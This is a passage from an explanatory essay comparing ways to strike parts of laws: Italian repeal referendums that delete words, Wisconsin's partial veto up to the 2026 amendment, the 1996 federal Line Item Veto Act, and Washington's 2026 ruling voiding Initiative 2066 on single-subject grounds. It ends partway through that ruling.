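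For the 2018 health vote, the Oregon Legislature had a joint committee draft the ballot title but required 14 days of public comment on the draft. In 2026 a legislative committee wrote the explanatory statement and the financial estimate, while the attorney general remained responsible for the title.

The description matters especially when a vote covers only part of an act, because voters need to know what will remain. Voters may respond differently to a title that mentions only a higher gas tax than to one that also names the services that depend on it. Legislators know the act well but want it to survive, while petitioners have the opposite interest. Voters kept the funding in 2018, when legislators drafted the title, and struck it in 2026, when legislators did not, but the two votes differed in too many other ways to attribute either result to the wording.

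## Italy: repealing parts of a law by deleting words

Italian voters can petition to strike single words from most statutes in force, not just whole sections as in Oregon. The words that remain may form a rule that parliament never passed. A governor of Wisconsin can do something similar to a spending bill.

### How a repeal referendum works

Article 75 of the Italian constitution allows a referendum to repeal a law "in whole or in part", in the Italian Senate's English translation. Either 500,000 voters or five regional councils can demand one, and the result counts only if more than half of the electorate votes. Laws on amnesties, pardons, treaties, taxes and the budget are excluded, so Italians could not use this referendum to challenge tax increases as Oregon's petition did.

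Italians can challenge a statute that is decades old, while Swiss and Oregon petitioners have about three months to challenge a new one.

Promoters write the question themselves, in a form a 1970 law prescribes. It asks whether voters want a law repealed and, for a partial repeal, lists the articles or exact words to delete. It cannot add or move words. A Yes vote deletes the words and a No vote keeps them, the reverse of a Swiss or Oregon ballot. An office of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, checks the signatures and confirms that the law is still in force. The Constitutional Court then decides whether the question may go to voters. If No wins, promoters must wait five years before trying again.

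The 1970 law on repeal referendums was half of a logroll. According to Gratteri's *«Una modifica di carattere lessicale»*, the Christian Democrats stopped obstructing a bill to legalize divorce, and in return the secular parties passed the referendum rules. These gave opponents of divorce a chance to repeal the divorce law by popular vote, which they tried and failed to do in 1974.

### Sixty-five percent and the Senate

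Many rules contain a condition, and deleting the condition can create a new rule. If a park's regulations admit dogs "on a lead", deleting those three words admits all dogs. In 1993, Italian voters removed a condition from the Senate's electoral law in this way.

The Senate then had 315 elected seats and 238 constituencies. A candidate who won 65 percent of the vote in a constituency took its seat outright, but this had happened only once or twice. In practice, parties shared the seats in each region in proportion to their votes. The table gives a shortened translation of the key sentence of Article 17.

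| | Who wins the constituency |
|---|---|
| Before | The candidate with the most valid votes, in any case not less than 65 percent of their total |
| After | The candidate with the most valid votes |

Suppose three candidates in a constituency win 40, 35 and 25 percent. The old text required 65 percent to win the seat, so none of them wins it and their votes go into the regional proportional count. Under the new text, the candidate with 40 percent wins the seat. The deletion made this change in all 238 constituencies and left only the other 77 seats to the proportional count.

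The petition also had to cut words elsewhere so that the rest of the law still worked, as the Constitutional Court explains in *Sentenza 32/1993*. The old law excluded from the proportional count every vote from a constituency that already had a winner. Once every constituency had a winner, no votes would have remained for allocating the 77 seats. Deleting three more words meant that only votes for the winners were excluded. Another cut turned a rule about the last constituency without a winner into a tie-break in favor of the older candidate.

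Until 1992, the key sentence was harder to cut because it required "a number of valid votes not less than 65 percent of the voters". Deleting the percentage would have left the incomplete phrase "a number of valid votes not less". Peppino Calderisi, one of the promoters, noticed that the Senate was about to amend this sentence for a minor reason involving blank ballots. He persuaded a senator, Lorenzo Strik Lievers, to propose the wording in the first row of the table. Strik Lievers told the chamber in February 1991 that the change was merely technical, and it passed easily.

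Newspapers revealed its purpose that August, and President Francesco Cossiga sent the bill back to parliament, officially for other reasons. In January 1992 the Chamber of Deputies passed it again with three votes against, and the Senate passed it with none against. Gratteri interprets this as a silent surrender by a parliament that could not agree on electoral reform and was willing to let voters impose it. The deletion worked because legislators had supplied a sentence that made sense without its ending, and by the final vote they could have learned from the newspapers why it was written that way.

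On April 18, 1993, 82.7 percent voted Yes on a turnout of 77 percent, according to the Ministero dell'Interno's *Referendum popolari*, the official record of results. Voters answered eight separate questions that day, and the Yes share ranged from 55 percent to 90 percent, with the highest share for ending public funding for parties.

Even a veto this precise can only produce rules whose words are already in the law. Voters who thought 65 percent too high but wanted a threshold of 50 percent could not vote for it, because no deletion would have produced that number. Parliament could have added such a threshold afterwards, since it may amend the law that remains after a referendum, although it may not simply restore what voters have repealed. That August, Parliament passed new electoral laws for both chambers.

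### Ninety-seven articles in one question

Petitioners can also bundle many provisions into one question. In 1977, campaigners from the small Radical Party submitted a question that would have repealed all or part of 97 articles of the 1930 penal code. The articles dealt with life imprisonment, blasphemy, strikes, state secrets and obscene publications, among other subjects. The office at the Court of Cassation accepted the question because all the articles belonged to one code.

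In *Sentenza 16/1978* (1978), the Constitutional Court rejected a referendum question that combined unrelated matters. Article 75 of the Constitution does not limit how many matters a question may cover, and the promoters argued that its list of excluded laws was complete. They added that voters could reject a question they found confusing. The Court replied that voters must be free to choose, and that a single answer to unrelated matters takes this freedom away. Since then, every question has had to be homogeneous, meaning that one common principle must connect everything it would delete.

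Consider a voter who wanted to abolish the crime of blasphemy but keep life imprisonment. The Court went through the options open to such a person:

- A Yes would repeal both, including a rule the voter wanted to keep.
- A No would keep both, and the five-year wait would then block another attempt on blasphemy.
- Abstaining would give up any influence over either.

The Court concluded that all three distort the result, and that "the sovereignty of the people does not entail the sovereignty of the promoters". A petitioner who writes a repeal question can attach an unpopular deletion to a popular one, just as the committee attaches a rider to a bill in Gilbert's account.

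The Court would have preferred a procedure for splitting such a question, or for checking it before anyone signed, but the 1970 law contained neither. The Court therefore had to refuse all 97 repeals, including any that would have been acceptable alone, even though more than half a million people had already signed.

Homogeneity now also matters for laws that the government writes. Italian governments can issue emergency decrees, which lapse unless parliament turns them into law within 60 days. A study by the Corte costituzionale (2025) surveys the Court's rulings on whether such decrees, and the laws that confirm them, are homogeneous. Under Italy's rules, Argentina's decree 70/2023, which mixed labor, mining and sports clubs, would have been vulnerable both to lapsing without parliament's approval and to a challenge for lack of homogeneity.

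### What a deletion may create

By 1991 promoters had turned to electoral laws, and the government's lawyers raised a more basic objection. They argued that a petition that deletes words to produce a new rule is in effect a referendum to pass a new law. The constitution provides no such referendum, although citizens can send parliament a bill if 50,000 voters sign it.

The Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 47/1991* allows promoters to delete words that mean nothing by themselves if this makes the referendum question clearer. But the new rule has to follow directly from the deletion, and if the law concerns an elected body that the constitution requires, the remaining text must be complete enough to hold an election. The Court applied this test to three questions and admitted only one.

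The question it admitted concerned elections to the Chamber of Deputies. Voters chose a party's list and could then name three or four candidates from it, depending on the size of the constituency. The promoters wanted to allow only one name, because combinations of names made fraud easier. One sentence of the law let a voter express "the preference" for candidates on the chosen list. The next sentence set the number at three or four, and the promoters proposed deleting that sentence.

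Critics pointed out that a law that gave no number might allow unlimited preferences. The Court answered that in ordinary Italian "the preference", in the singular, means one. The petition also removed the option to identify a candidate by number instead of by name. The Court accepted this as part of the same purpose, since a single, clearly written preference would be harder to falsify. Voters approved the question in June 1991.

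The Court refused an earlier version of the Senate question, for two main reasons:

- The question pursued two aims, abolishing the 65 percent threshold and giving each seat to the candidate with the most votes. A voter might want the first without the second.
- The remaining text was ambiguous. It could have meant that the leading candidate won in every constituency, or that only the candidate with the most votes in the whole region did. A dispute over this might have left Italy temporarily unable to elect a Senate.

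Two years later the Court admitted a question with the same purpose, and voters approved it. The new petition kept the officials who declared the winner in each constituency, and they would do so before the proportional count began. The wording that Strik Lievers had introduced also made the effect of the deletion clear, because without the threshold the sentence could only mean that the leading candidate won.

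The question was no longer ambiguous, but voters who wanted to drop the threshold without giving every seat to the leading candidate still could not vote for one change without the other, as in 1991. The Court considered that the question now had a single aim, because one result necessarily followed from the other. In this case, whether the question was homogeneous depended on how parliament had worded the law as well as on what voters might want to decide separately.

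In later rulings, the Court distinguished between deletions that let an existing rule apply more widely and deletions that create a new one. *Da un sistema elettorale misto a uno maggioritario puro via referendum abrogativo* discusses a question on the Chamber's 1993 electoral law, which still allocated some seats proportionally. The Court allowed a vote on removing those proportional seats because the deletion would not have replaced parliament's system with a wholly different one. In 1997, it rejected a question about advertising on public television because the deletions would have joined unrelated fragments of text into a new rule.

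The Court refused another petition in 2020. Regional councils led by the right wanted single-member constituencies for all seats in parliament, which required redrawing the map. Parliament had recently given the government a power to redraw constituencies for a different reason, and the petition would have cut words from that law so that the government could use the power for the new system. The Court found this too manipulative. Sorrentino (2021), in *L'irrisolta questione della manipolatività referendaria*, calls the 1997 ruling an awkward precedent and considers the issue unresolved.

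The 1993 question shows why the distinction is hard to maintain. It passes the later test because the sentence already contained the rule that the candidate with the most votes wins. But an amendment arranged by the promoters had added that rule only a year earlier.

### Five questions in June 2025

On June 8 and 9, 2025, Italians voted on five repeal questions, each on its own ballot paper. The CGIL, Italy's largest trade union federation, promoted the four on labor law, and a committee of associations promoted the one on citizenship (Gagliardi, *Referendum without quorum, 30% turnout*, 2025). The question titles in *Referendum abrogativi 8* (2025), a results sheet from the Comune di Genzano di Roma, show how different the subjects were.

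| Question | What a Yes would have deleted | Intended effect | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissals | A whole decree of 2015, part of a labor reform called the Jobs Act | More workers could get their jobs back after an unlawful dismissal | 88.9% |
| Small firms | Words that cap compensation for unlawful dismissal | Judges could award more | 87.5% |
| Temporary contracts | Parts of the rules on their use, length and renewal | Employers would need a reason even for short contracts | 89.0% |
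| Accidents at contractors | An exception that shields a client company from liability for a contractor's specific risks | The client would share liability | About 87% |
| Citizenship | The ten-year residence rule for non-EU adults, and some words in a five-year rule | They could apply after five years | About 65% |

The citizenship question shows how a petition can change a number in a law just by deleting words. The law required ten years of legal residence from most non-EU adults, but only five from adults adopted by an Italian citizen. The petition removed the ten-year rule. From the five-year rule it deleted the words "adopted by an Italian citizen" and "after the adoption", so that the rule would cover every foreign adult. Promoters could not have used this method to set the requirement at seven years, because the law's text did not contain that number.

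The exact shares for the first three questions come from Italy News' *No quorum reached in June 2025 referendum* (2025). Support was nearly the same across the labor questions but more than twenty points lower on the citizenship question. If practically the same people answered all five, more than a fifth of them must have voted Yes on dismissals and No on citizenship. A single question covering both would have forced those people to give up one of their two opinions, and the result would not have shown that they existed. The homogeneity requirement would have ruled out such a question.

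None of the five results took effect. Turnout within Italy was 30.58 percent, according to VareseNews' *L'affluenza nel Varesotto per il referendum è stata del 29%* (2025). Opponents could defeat the questions by staying at home, so voters were probably much friendlier to repeal than non-voters. *Referendum 2025* (2025), by the Istituto Cattaneo, a research institute in Bologna, notes that historical and polling data had made the failure easy to predict. The parties in favor therefore treated the vote as a test of how many supporters they could mobilize against the government.

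Only about a fifth of the electorate voted Yes on citizenship. The five results are good evidence of how those who voted ranked the questions, but poor evidence of what most Italians wanted on any of them.

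## Item vetoes in Wisconsin and in the US federal government

Wisconsin governors can strike words from a spending bill, much as Italian petitioners do with a statute, and let the rest become law. But the governor makes the cuts alone, within days of the bill's passage, and legislators need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to reverse them.

The US president, like a Swiss voter in a referendum, must accept or reject a bill as a whole. A governor with an item veto can strike single items, usually sums of money, and sign the rest. Suppose a bill provides $50 million for hospitals and $5 million for a golf course, and the governor wants only the hospitals. With an item veto, the governor can strike the $5 million, but would otherwise probably sign the whole bill to fund the hospitals.

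Governors in 44 states have some form of item veto. In many of them, courts have ruled that a governor who keeps an item must also accept the conditions legislators attached to it. If a bill gives hospitals $50 million and requires them to open a rural clinic, the governor can't strike the requirement and keep the funding. Wisconsin's governors have had far more freedom.

### From whole provisions to single letters

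Wisconsin adopted its partial veto in 1930, soon after legislators began putting most state spending into one large budget bill. The amendment let the governor approve a spending bill "in whole or in part". In *State ex rel. Wisconsin Telephone Co. v. Henry* (1935), the state supreme court said the amendment was meant to discourage logrolls, bills that combine unrelated subjects to unite minorities behind them. The court also ruled that a governor could strike provisions that spent no money, as long as the remainder was a complete and workable law.

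By the 1970s, governors were deleting words from bills to create new rules. One bill let taxpayers contribute to a public campaign fund by adding a dollar to the tax they owed. Acting governor Martin Schreiber struck enough words that taxpayers could instead direct a dollar of the state's general revenue to the fund. The court upheld the veto in *State ex rel. Kleczka v. Conta* (1978), although the legislature had approved only voluntary contributions.

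Governor Tommy Thompson, a Republican, went further, using 290 partial vetoes on the 1987 budget. One provision let courts hold certain juvenile offenders for up to 48 hours. Thompson struck words and individual letters until the remaining ones spelled "ten days". Critics called this the Vanna White veto, after the game show hostess who turns over letters. The court upheld Thompson's vetoes in 1988, requiring only that the new rule concern the same subject as the old text. In 1990, voters banned governors from creating new words by striking letters.

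Governors could still join pieces of different sentences. In 2005 Jim Doyle, a Democrat, struck more than 700 words of a budget bill and left a 20-word sentence that moved $427 million out of the state's transportation fund. Voters banned this method in 2008, with 71 percent in favor.

| Amendment | What a governor may no longer do with a partial veto |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Create a new word by striking letters |
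| 2008 | Create a new sentence by combining parts of two or more sentences |
| 2026 | Create or increase a tax or fee, or authorize anyone else to do so |

The first two amendments banned specific veto methods but did not limit what a governor could achieve by other methods. Governors could still strike digits and whole words within a sentence.

### The year 2425

In 2017 Governor Scott Walker, a Republican, turned the date "December 31, 2018" into "December 3018" by striking a few characters in the middle. The veto stretched a one-year moratorium on certain school spending requests to a thousand years.

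Six years later Tony Evers, a Democrat, used the digits in a budget bill to raise a limit on school revenue. Wisconsin caps the amount per pupil that a school district can collect from general state aid and local property taxes combined. The 2023 bill raised the cap by $325 in each of the next two school years, and Evers cut the phrase that limited the increases to those years.

| | Key phrase |
|---|---|
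| As the legislature passed it | the 2023–24 school year and the 2024–25 school year, add $325 |
| As Evers signed it | 2023–2425, add $325 |

The $325 increase now recurs every year until 2425, when the cap would be $130,650 per pupil higher than in 2022–23. The $325 is not adjusted for inflation, so if prices rise by 2 percent a year, the last of the 402 increases will buy what roughly 12 cents bought in 2023.

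The veto's more important effect was to change what happens when legislators and the governor don't agree. Under the legislature's text, the cap would have stopped rising in 2025 unless they agreed on another increase, whereas Evers's text raises it by $325 a year unless they agree to stop. A legislature that wants a smaller increase has to pass a bill, which the governor can veto. Republicans had the two-thirds majority needed for an override in the state Senate but were two seats short in the Assembly.

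The deletion worked only because legislators had written the years in digits. If they had used words, Evers could not have reached 2425, because the word "hundred" would have been missing. Italian promoters face the same limit when they look for a number in an old statute.

### The court's ruling of 2025

Two taxpayers challenged the veto, and in April 2025 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld it by four votes to three in *LeMieux v. Evers*. Justice Jill Karofsky rejected both of the taxpayers' arguments in the majority opinion.

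First, the taxpayers argued that Evers had not approved a "part" of the bill, because 402 years cannot be part of two years. They relied on a 1995 decision that let governors replace an appropriation with a smaller one, on the reasoning that a smaller sum is part of a larger one, and they wanted the court to apply the same test to periods of time. Karofsky replied that the test applied only when a governor wrote in a new figure, which Evers had not done. Earlier decisions had allowed governors to change policy through ordinary deletions, even drastically, if a complete and workable law remained, and the taxpayers had not asked the court to overrule those decisions.

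They also argued that striking digits to make a new number amounts to striking letters to make a new word, which the 1990 amendment forbids. The majority held that digits are not letters in ordinary usage. Governors had been striking digits before 1990, so legislators could have banned that too in the same amendment.

Justice Brian Hagedorn, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the constitution gives lawmaking to the legislature, and that the court's precedents had allowed a governor to enact rules that no legislator had proposed or voted for. The objection is strong in principle, because Evers's veto created a period of time that had appeared in no draft, whereas an item veto that strikes a golf course from a bill leaves only provisions the legislature approved.

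The majority opinion was narrow and left the power's proper limits for others to decide. It mentioned ways legislators could protect themselves, including more careful drafting, a constitutional amendment, and putting policy into bills that spend no money, which a governor can veto only as a whole. The court had restricted the power as recently as 2020, when it struck down three of Evers's partial vetoes from the previous budget in *Bartlett v. Evers*. But the Wisconsin Legislature's *2025 Senate Joint Resolution 116* (2025) notes that the justices did not agree on their reasons, so later governors had little guidance.

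### The amendment of November 2026

Legislators had begun work on an amendment before the court ruled. In Wisconsin, an amendment must pass two successive legislatures and then win a popular vote, and the governor has no say. The second legislature approved it by 18 votes to 15 in the Senate and 54 to 41 in the Assembly, according to Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin voters to decide on a constitutional amendment* (2026). Neither margin would have been enough to override a veto.

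Supporters of the amendment presented it as a question of who may raise taxes. Naponiello (2026), in *Wisconsin Partial Veto Amendment*, accepted the original idea of a precise veto over spending but objected that a governor could now use the veto to raise taxes alone. Opponents saw the amendment as another attempt by Republican legislators to weaken Evers, according to Redman (2026), in *Wisconsin voters pass two of three constitutional amendments*.

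Voters approved it on November 3, 2026, with about 51 percent in favor. With 98 percent of the vote counted, it led by 1,302,896 to 1,266,838, a margin of about 36,000. WFRV's *2/3 State Referendums fail on the November 3 Wisconsin ballot* (2026) gave these totals but reported the amendment as defeated. The station had apparently swapped Yes and No, since its larger share, 50.7 percent, matches the Yes share that Redman reported. Goldstein's *Two Wisconsin Republican constitutional amendments pass, one fails* (2026) also reported that voters approved the amendment. The state's deadline for certifying the count was December 1, and under a rule in Justia's *2025 Wisconsin Statutes & Annotations* (2025), an amendment that gives no starting date takes effect when the elections commission certifies it.

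The same ballot included two other amendments from the same legislators. A ban on preferential treatment by race or sex passed with 57 percent of the vote, while a ban on closing places of worship in emergencies failed, with 52 percent against. Wisconsin's constitution requires a separate vote on each amendment, so voters could accept two and reject the third.

The new limit covers vetoes that "authorize" a tax increase as well as those that impose one. Legislators probably had the 2023 veto in mind, because the higher revenue cap it created is not itself a tax but lets school districts levy more. The amendment does not undo that veto, since it restricts only what a governor may do when approving a bill.

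It also leaves governors free to use the same trick to hold down taxes and spending. Walker's thousand-year moratorium restrained school spending, so a governor could probably do the same today. A governor could also still extend a temporary tax cut by centuries, or make a temporary program permanent, as long as the change did not raise a tax or fee. A future court may also have to decide whether to measure an increase against the bill or against existing law. Suppose legislators pass a bill that cuts a fee from $50 to $30, and the governor strikes the cut. The fee is then higher than in the bill but the same as in existing law. Existing law is the more sensible baseline, because calling that veto an increase would take away something governors could do with the simplest kind of item veto.

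### The federal act of 1996

Ulysses Grant asked Congress for an item veto in 1873, and many later presidents repeated the request. Congress agreed in 1996, when a Republican majority passed the Line Item Veto Act, which gave the power to a Democratic president, Bill Clinton.

The US Constitution requires the president to sign or return a whole bill, so Congress tried to work around the requirement. Under the act, the president first signed the entire bill into law. He then had five days, not counting Sundays, to "cancel" parts of it by sending Congress a special message. He could cancel three kinds of provision:

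- a sum that Congress had appropriated for a particular purpose
- a new item of direct spending, such as an addition to a benefit program
- a tax break that helped 100 or fewer taxpayers

The president had to cancel an item in full, so he could not reduce a $10 million grant to $6 million. He also could not change a grant's purpose by striking words, as a Wisconsin governor might. For each cancellation, he had to find that it would reduce the deficit without impairing essential government functions or harming the national interest.

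A cancellation took effect as soon as Congress received the message. To restore an item, Congress had to pass a new bill, which the president could veto in the ordinary way. Congress therefore needed a two-thirds vote in each chamber to keep an item against the president's wishes, even though a majority in each had been enough to put it into law.

Clinton cancelled 82 items from 11 laws in 1997. The largest group was 38 military construction projects worth $287 million. Congress passed a bill to restore all 38, and Clinton vetoed it. In February 1998 both chambers overrode his veto, by 347 votes to 69 in the House and 78 to 20 in the Senate. By then the administration had admitted that it had cancelled some of the projects using outdated information.

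The bill that restored the 38 projects was itself a package, and probably a logroll, since many of them might have had trouble getting the votes of two thirds of Congress alone. An item veto can break up a bundle, but legislators can reassemble it if they are allowed to restore the items in a single bill.

The cancellations that survived would have saved less than $600 million over five years, which is less than 0.01 percent of the about $9 trillion the federal government spent in that time. This was a limited test, however, because Clinton used the act for less than a year and it did not apply to existing benefit programs, which made up much of the budget.

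### Why the Supreme Court struck it down

Members of Congress who had voted against the act sued first, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that they could not sue because they had suffered no personal injury. People who had lost money because of cancellations then sued. New York City and several health care groups challenged the cancellation of a provision that would have spared New York State a possible federal claim for up to $2.6 billion in Medicaid money. A group of Idaho potato growers challenged the cancellation of a tax break for owners who sold food-processing plants to farmers' cooperatives.

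In *Clinton v. City of New York*, decided in June 1998, the court struck down the act by six votes to three. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a president who vetoes a bill under the Constitution returns the whole bill before it becomes law, whereas Clinton had cancelled parts of statutes after signing them. In legal and practical effect, Stevens wrote, Clinton had amended two acts of Congress, and the Constitution allows amendment or repeal only through a bill that both chambers pass and then present to the president.

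The government replied that Congress had often given presidents similar discretion. A law of 1890, for example, told the president to suspend import duty exemptions for countries that treated American goods unfairly. Stevens answered that the president had carried out Congress's policy under that law when certain facts arose abroad, whereas Clinton had rejected Congress's policy on the basis of the same facts Congress had considered days earlier.

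Justice Antonin Scalia rejected this distinction. Congress may lawfully appropriate "up to" $10 million and let the president decide how much to spend. He thought letting the president cancel the $10 million was no different in substance. Scalia was right that the two arrangements could produce identical budgets, but they differ in the text of the law, and the majority's objection was about who may change that text.

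Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent dealt directly with bundling. When the founders wrote the veto clause, Congress could put each appropriation in its own bill, so the president could judge them one at a time. A modern spending law may contain thousands of appropriations, and Congress can't realistically pass a separate bill for each. Breyer saw the act as a way to restore the choice among individual appropriations that presidents had lost as government grew.

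In 1995 the Senate had passed a version of the act that stayed closer to the old practice. Clerks would have split each spending bill into a separate bill for each item before it went to the president, who could then have vetoed any of them whole. This would have produced nearly the same result as cancellation by changing the package instead of the veto. It raised constitutional doubts of its own, because Congress would have voted on the original bill and not on the pieces.

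Under a 1974 law, presidents can still ask Congress to withdraw money. The president may withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the request, but must then release it if Congress has not agreed. Inaction by Congress therefore preserves the spending, whereas under the 1996 act inaction ended it. In July 2025 Congress withdrew about $9 billion at President Donald Trump's request. The following month, Trump asked it to withdraw another $4.9 billion, so late in the budget year that the authority to spend the money would expire before the 45 days ended. Inaction therefore favored the president again. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, considers the tactic illegal. In September the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion of the money while a lawsuit continued.

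### What happens to state spending

In *The Line Item Veto and Public Sector Budgets* (1988), Douglas Holtz-Eakin compared the budgets of states whose governors have an item veto with those of states whose governors lack one. The veto made little difference to how much states spent over the long run, although its supporters usually promise lower spending. Holtz-Eakin found some effect in the short run under particular political conditions, especially when the governor's party did not control the legislature.

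In *Line-Item Veto: Where Is Thy Sting?* (1990), John Carter and David Schap similarly found that the item veto had no systematic effect on state spending. They argued that theory gives no firm reason to expect one, because the effect depends on what governors and legislators want.

Glenn Abney and Thomas Lauth (1985) surveyed legislative budget officers and concluded that governors used item vetoes more for partisan purposes than to save money. James Gosling (1986) examined Wisconsin's budgets and found that its governors mostly used partial vetoes to pursue their own policies, as Evers later did.

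An item veto can give governors more influence over the budget without changing total spending. In *Do Governors Get What They Want?* (1993), James Dearden and Thomas Husted compared the budgets that governors proposed with those that legislatures enacted, and found that governors with an item veto got budgets closer to their proposals. Some governors propose more than the legislature wants and others less, so greater influence for all of them could leave average spending about the same.

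The null results are also less conclusive than they look. Only six states lack an item veto (Indiana, Nevada, New Hampshire, North Carolina, Rhode Island and Vermont), and they differ from the other 44 in many ways. States rarely adopt or abolish the item veto, so researchers have few chances to compare the same state with and without it. Suppose an item veto saves one percent of a $40 billion budget, or $400 million. That is a worthwhile saving, but spending per person varies so much between states for other reasons that a comparison of 44 states with six could easily miss it.

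The timing of adoption also makes the item veto's effect on spending hard to measure. In *Endogenous Budget Institutions and Political Insulation* (2003), Rui de Figueiredo found that fiscal conservatives tended to adopt the item veto when they expected to lose power, so that it would restrain the bigger spenders who replaced them. If spending was about to rise in those states anyway, a real saving could look like no effect. The evidence is good enough to rule out the large savings some supporters promise, but not to distinguish a small saving from none.

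### Legislators who see the veto coming

The number of vetoes is a poor measure of the item veto's effect, because legislators try to predict what a governor will strike. If they leave a $5 million golf course out of a bill because they expect a veto, the power has saved that money without being used. Such savings would still show up in total spending, so this anticipation explains why governors strike little, but not why budgets hardly change.

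Legislators can also respond in ways that weaken the veto. They can merge the hospitals and the golf course into a single $55 million item for "health and recreation", so that the governor can no longer strike one without the other. To counter this, the 1996 act let the president cancel sums listed only in committee reports. Legislators can also add projects they expect the governor to remove. A member then gets credit at home for the golf course, the governor takes the blame for striking it, and spending is the same as if the project had never been added. A list of vetoes would overstate the savings in this case, just as it understates them when members leave out projects they expect the governor to veto.

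An item veto also helps governors who want to spend more. Suppose a governor wants a $50 million transit program and legislators want $20 million for projects in their own districts. A governor who could veto only the whole budget might not dare to, because doing so would close schools and offices. With an item veto, the governor can credibly threaten to strike just the local projects, and legislators may save them by funding the transit program, which would raise spending by $50 million.

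Finally, an item veto makes it harder for a governor to strike bargains. In the following example, a group of legislators holds the deciding votes on two programs, and doing nothing is worth zero to both sides.

| | Governor | Deciding legislators |
|---|---|---|
| Schools alone | 10 | −2 |
| Stadium alone | −4 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 3 |

If the governor can veto only whole bills, the legislators pass both programs together and the governor signs, since a gain of 6 is better than nothing. If the governor has an item veto, the legislators can see that the governor would strike the stadium and leave them with a loss of 2. They therefore vote against the bill, and the governor gets nothing instead of 6.

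The governor can save the deal by promising not to strike the stadium. The legislators have some reason to believe the promise, because the governor will need their votes again next year and breaking it would make the next deal harder. If the governor keeps the promise, both programs pass and spending is the same as it would be without an item veto. This may be one reason the item veto has so little visible effect on budgets.

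An electorate, unlike a governor, can't promise legislators to leave a provision alone. Legislative bargains are therefore probably more fragile when citizens can strike single provisions than when a governor can, and the modest effects of item vetoes in the states may not carry over to popular vetoes.

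## Washington State 2026: a court voids an initiative for covering more than one subject

An item veto lets a governor reject parts of a package that legislators have already passed. Most American states also have a single-subject rule, which limits a bill or an initiative to one subject, and a court can void a law that breaks the rule. In September 2026, Washington's supreme court voided an initiative for this reason, 22 months after voters had approved it.

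### Local favors and laws that nobody could find

Courts usually explain the single-subject rule as a ban on logrolling. To find out what the rule's drafters intended, *Against the Single-Subject Rule for the Citizen Initiative* (Marshfield, 2026) reviews all 63 known debates in which a state constitutional convention introduced and discussed it. The debates, the earliest from 1837, mostly concerned two problems.

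One problem was special laws, which apply to a single person, company or place. Early state legislatures granted divorces, chartered corporations one by one and voted money to particular towns. Delegates to Indiana's convention of 1850 estimated that more than 66 percent of the state's laws were special, and later scholars put the share for 1849 and 1850 at about 90 percent.

Special laws encourage logrolling because each favor greatly benefits one town and harms everyone else only a little. Legislators can combine dozens of such favors in one bill even if the state as a whole loses on each. Marshfield notes that reckless special legislation drove a third of the states to default on their debts in the 1830s and 1840s. New Jersey adopted the first general single-subject rule in 1844.

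The other problem was that laws were hard to find. Nobody had sorted the growing number of statutes by topic, so readers could easily miss a clause about inheritance in an act about turnpikes. If each act dealt with one subject and named it in the title, readers could use the titles as an index. Marshfield considers this concern outdated.

Both problems arose in legislatures, decades before any state had the initiative. Conventions began to extend the rule to initiatives in 1912, when Ohio's delegates decided that citizens should face the same limits as legislators. Marshfield calls this assumption uncritical. But a speaker at the Massachusetts convention of 1917–18 specifically feared that rich interests would persuade voters to grant them privileges that no legislature would. The speaker blamed special laws for nine-tenths of all "log-rolling and graft and corruption".

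Marshfield concludes that nothing in this history requires courts to strike down a measure on general policy just because its parts appeal to different groups of voters. The history convincingly explains why the rule arose, but it doesn't settle what the rule means. The usual wording is "one subject", with no exception for general policy. Washington's constitution of 1889 also bans many kinds of special law in a separate clause, so its single-subject clause presumably serves another purpose.

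Courts used to apply the rule to initiatives leniently, requiring only some rational connection between the parts. Since about 2000, Marshfield writes, they have been much stricter.

### Thirteen sections on natural gas

Initiative 2066 targeted several policies that Washington had adopted to move buildings and utilities away from natural gas. The Building Industry Association of Washington, which represents homebuilders, drafted it. The association gathered signatures with Let's Go Washington, a conservative political committee, according to KIRO 7's *WA Supreme Court strikes down voter-approved natural gas initiative, drawing sharp reactions* (2026).

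In the majority opinion in *Climate Solutions, et al. v. State of Washington, et al.* (2026), Chief Justice Debra Stephens sorts most of the initiative's 13 sections into four groups.

| Sections | What they would have done |
|---|---|
| 2–5 | Made utilities, their regulator and local governments ensure access to gas, and repealed parts of a 2024 law, the Decarbonization Act |
| 6–8 | Barred the state building code council from discouraging gas, and dropped a goal of zero-emission buildings by 2031 |
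| 9–11 | Barred cities, counties and local air pollution agencies from discouraging gas in any building |
| 12 | Repealed the Decarbonization Act's severability clause and several official findings on clean energy |

Part of the initiative worked like a popular veto, because it struck parts of an act the legislature had passed earlier the same year. But a veto referendum could not have changed the building codes, which an appointed council writes, or the powers local governments already had. An initiative could change all three at once.

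The initiative's text ran to 21 pages. Its ballot title, fewer than fifty words long, gave the subject as "regulating energy services, including natural gas and electrification". It described the measure as one that would repeal or prohibit certain laws that discouraged gas or promoted electrification, and would require some utilities and local governments to supply gas. The title didn't mention air pollution agencies or emission goals.

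In November 2024, 51.7 percent voted Yes on the initiative. More than five percent of voters left the question blank, a higher share than for any of the other three initiatives on the ballot, according to Climate Solutions' *Energy affordability and clean air on the line* (2026). So roughly 49 percent of the people who turned out voted Yes. Climate Solutions, an environmental group that led the lawsuit against the initiative, takes the blanks as a sign of confusion, but some of those voters may not have cared about gas.

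### How the court counted four subjects

Climate Solutions, other organizations, King County and the city of Seattle sued in December 2024. A trial judge, Sandra Widlan, struck down the whole initiative in March 2025. She called its text "so broad and free ranging" that its general topic was hard to state, as quoted in Ballotpedia's *Court strikes down Washington Initiative 2066, related to natural gas* (2025). She ruled that the initiative had more than one subject, that its title left subjects out, and that it changed existing laws without setting them out in full.

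On September 17, 2026, the supreme court agreed by six votes to three, but only on the first ground. Under Washington's constitution, "no bill shall embrace more than one subject". The court also applies this clause to initiatives because, in its view, voters who pass an initiative use the same lawmaking power as the legislature.

A measure can have many provisions and still have one subject. In earlier cases, the court had asked for "rational unity" when a title was broad, which meant that each provision had to relate to the general subject and to the other provisions. Initiative 2066 failed because the majority found "several discrete subjects" with "substantially distinct regulatory effects", according to a summary in the Climate Litigation Database's *Climate Solutions v. State*. The majority counted four:

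- requiring access to natural gas across the state
- amending statewide building codes
- limiting local authority over air quality standards
- repealing the Decarbonization Act's severability clause

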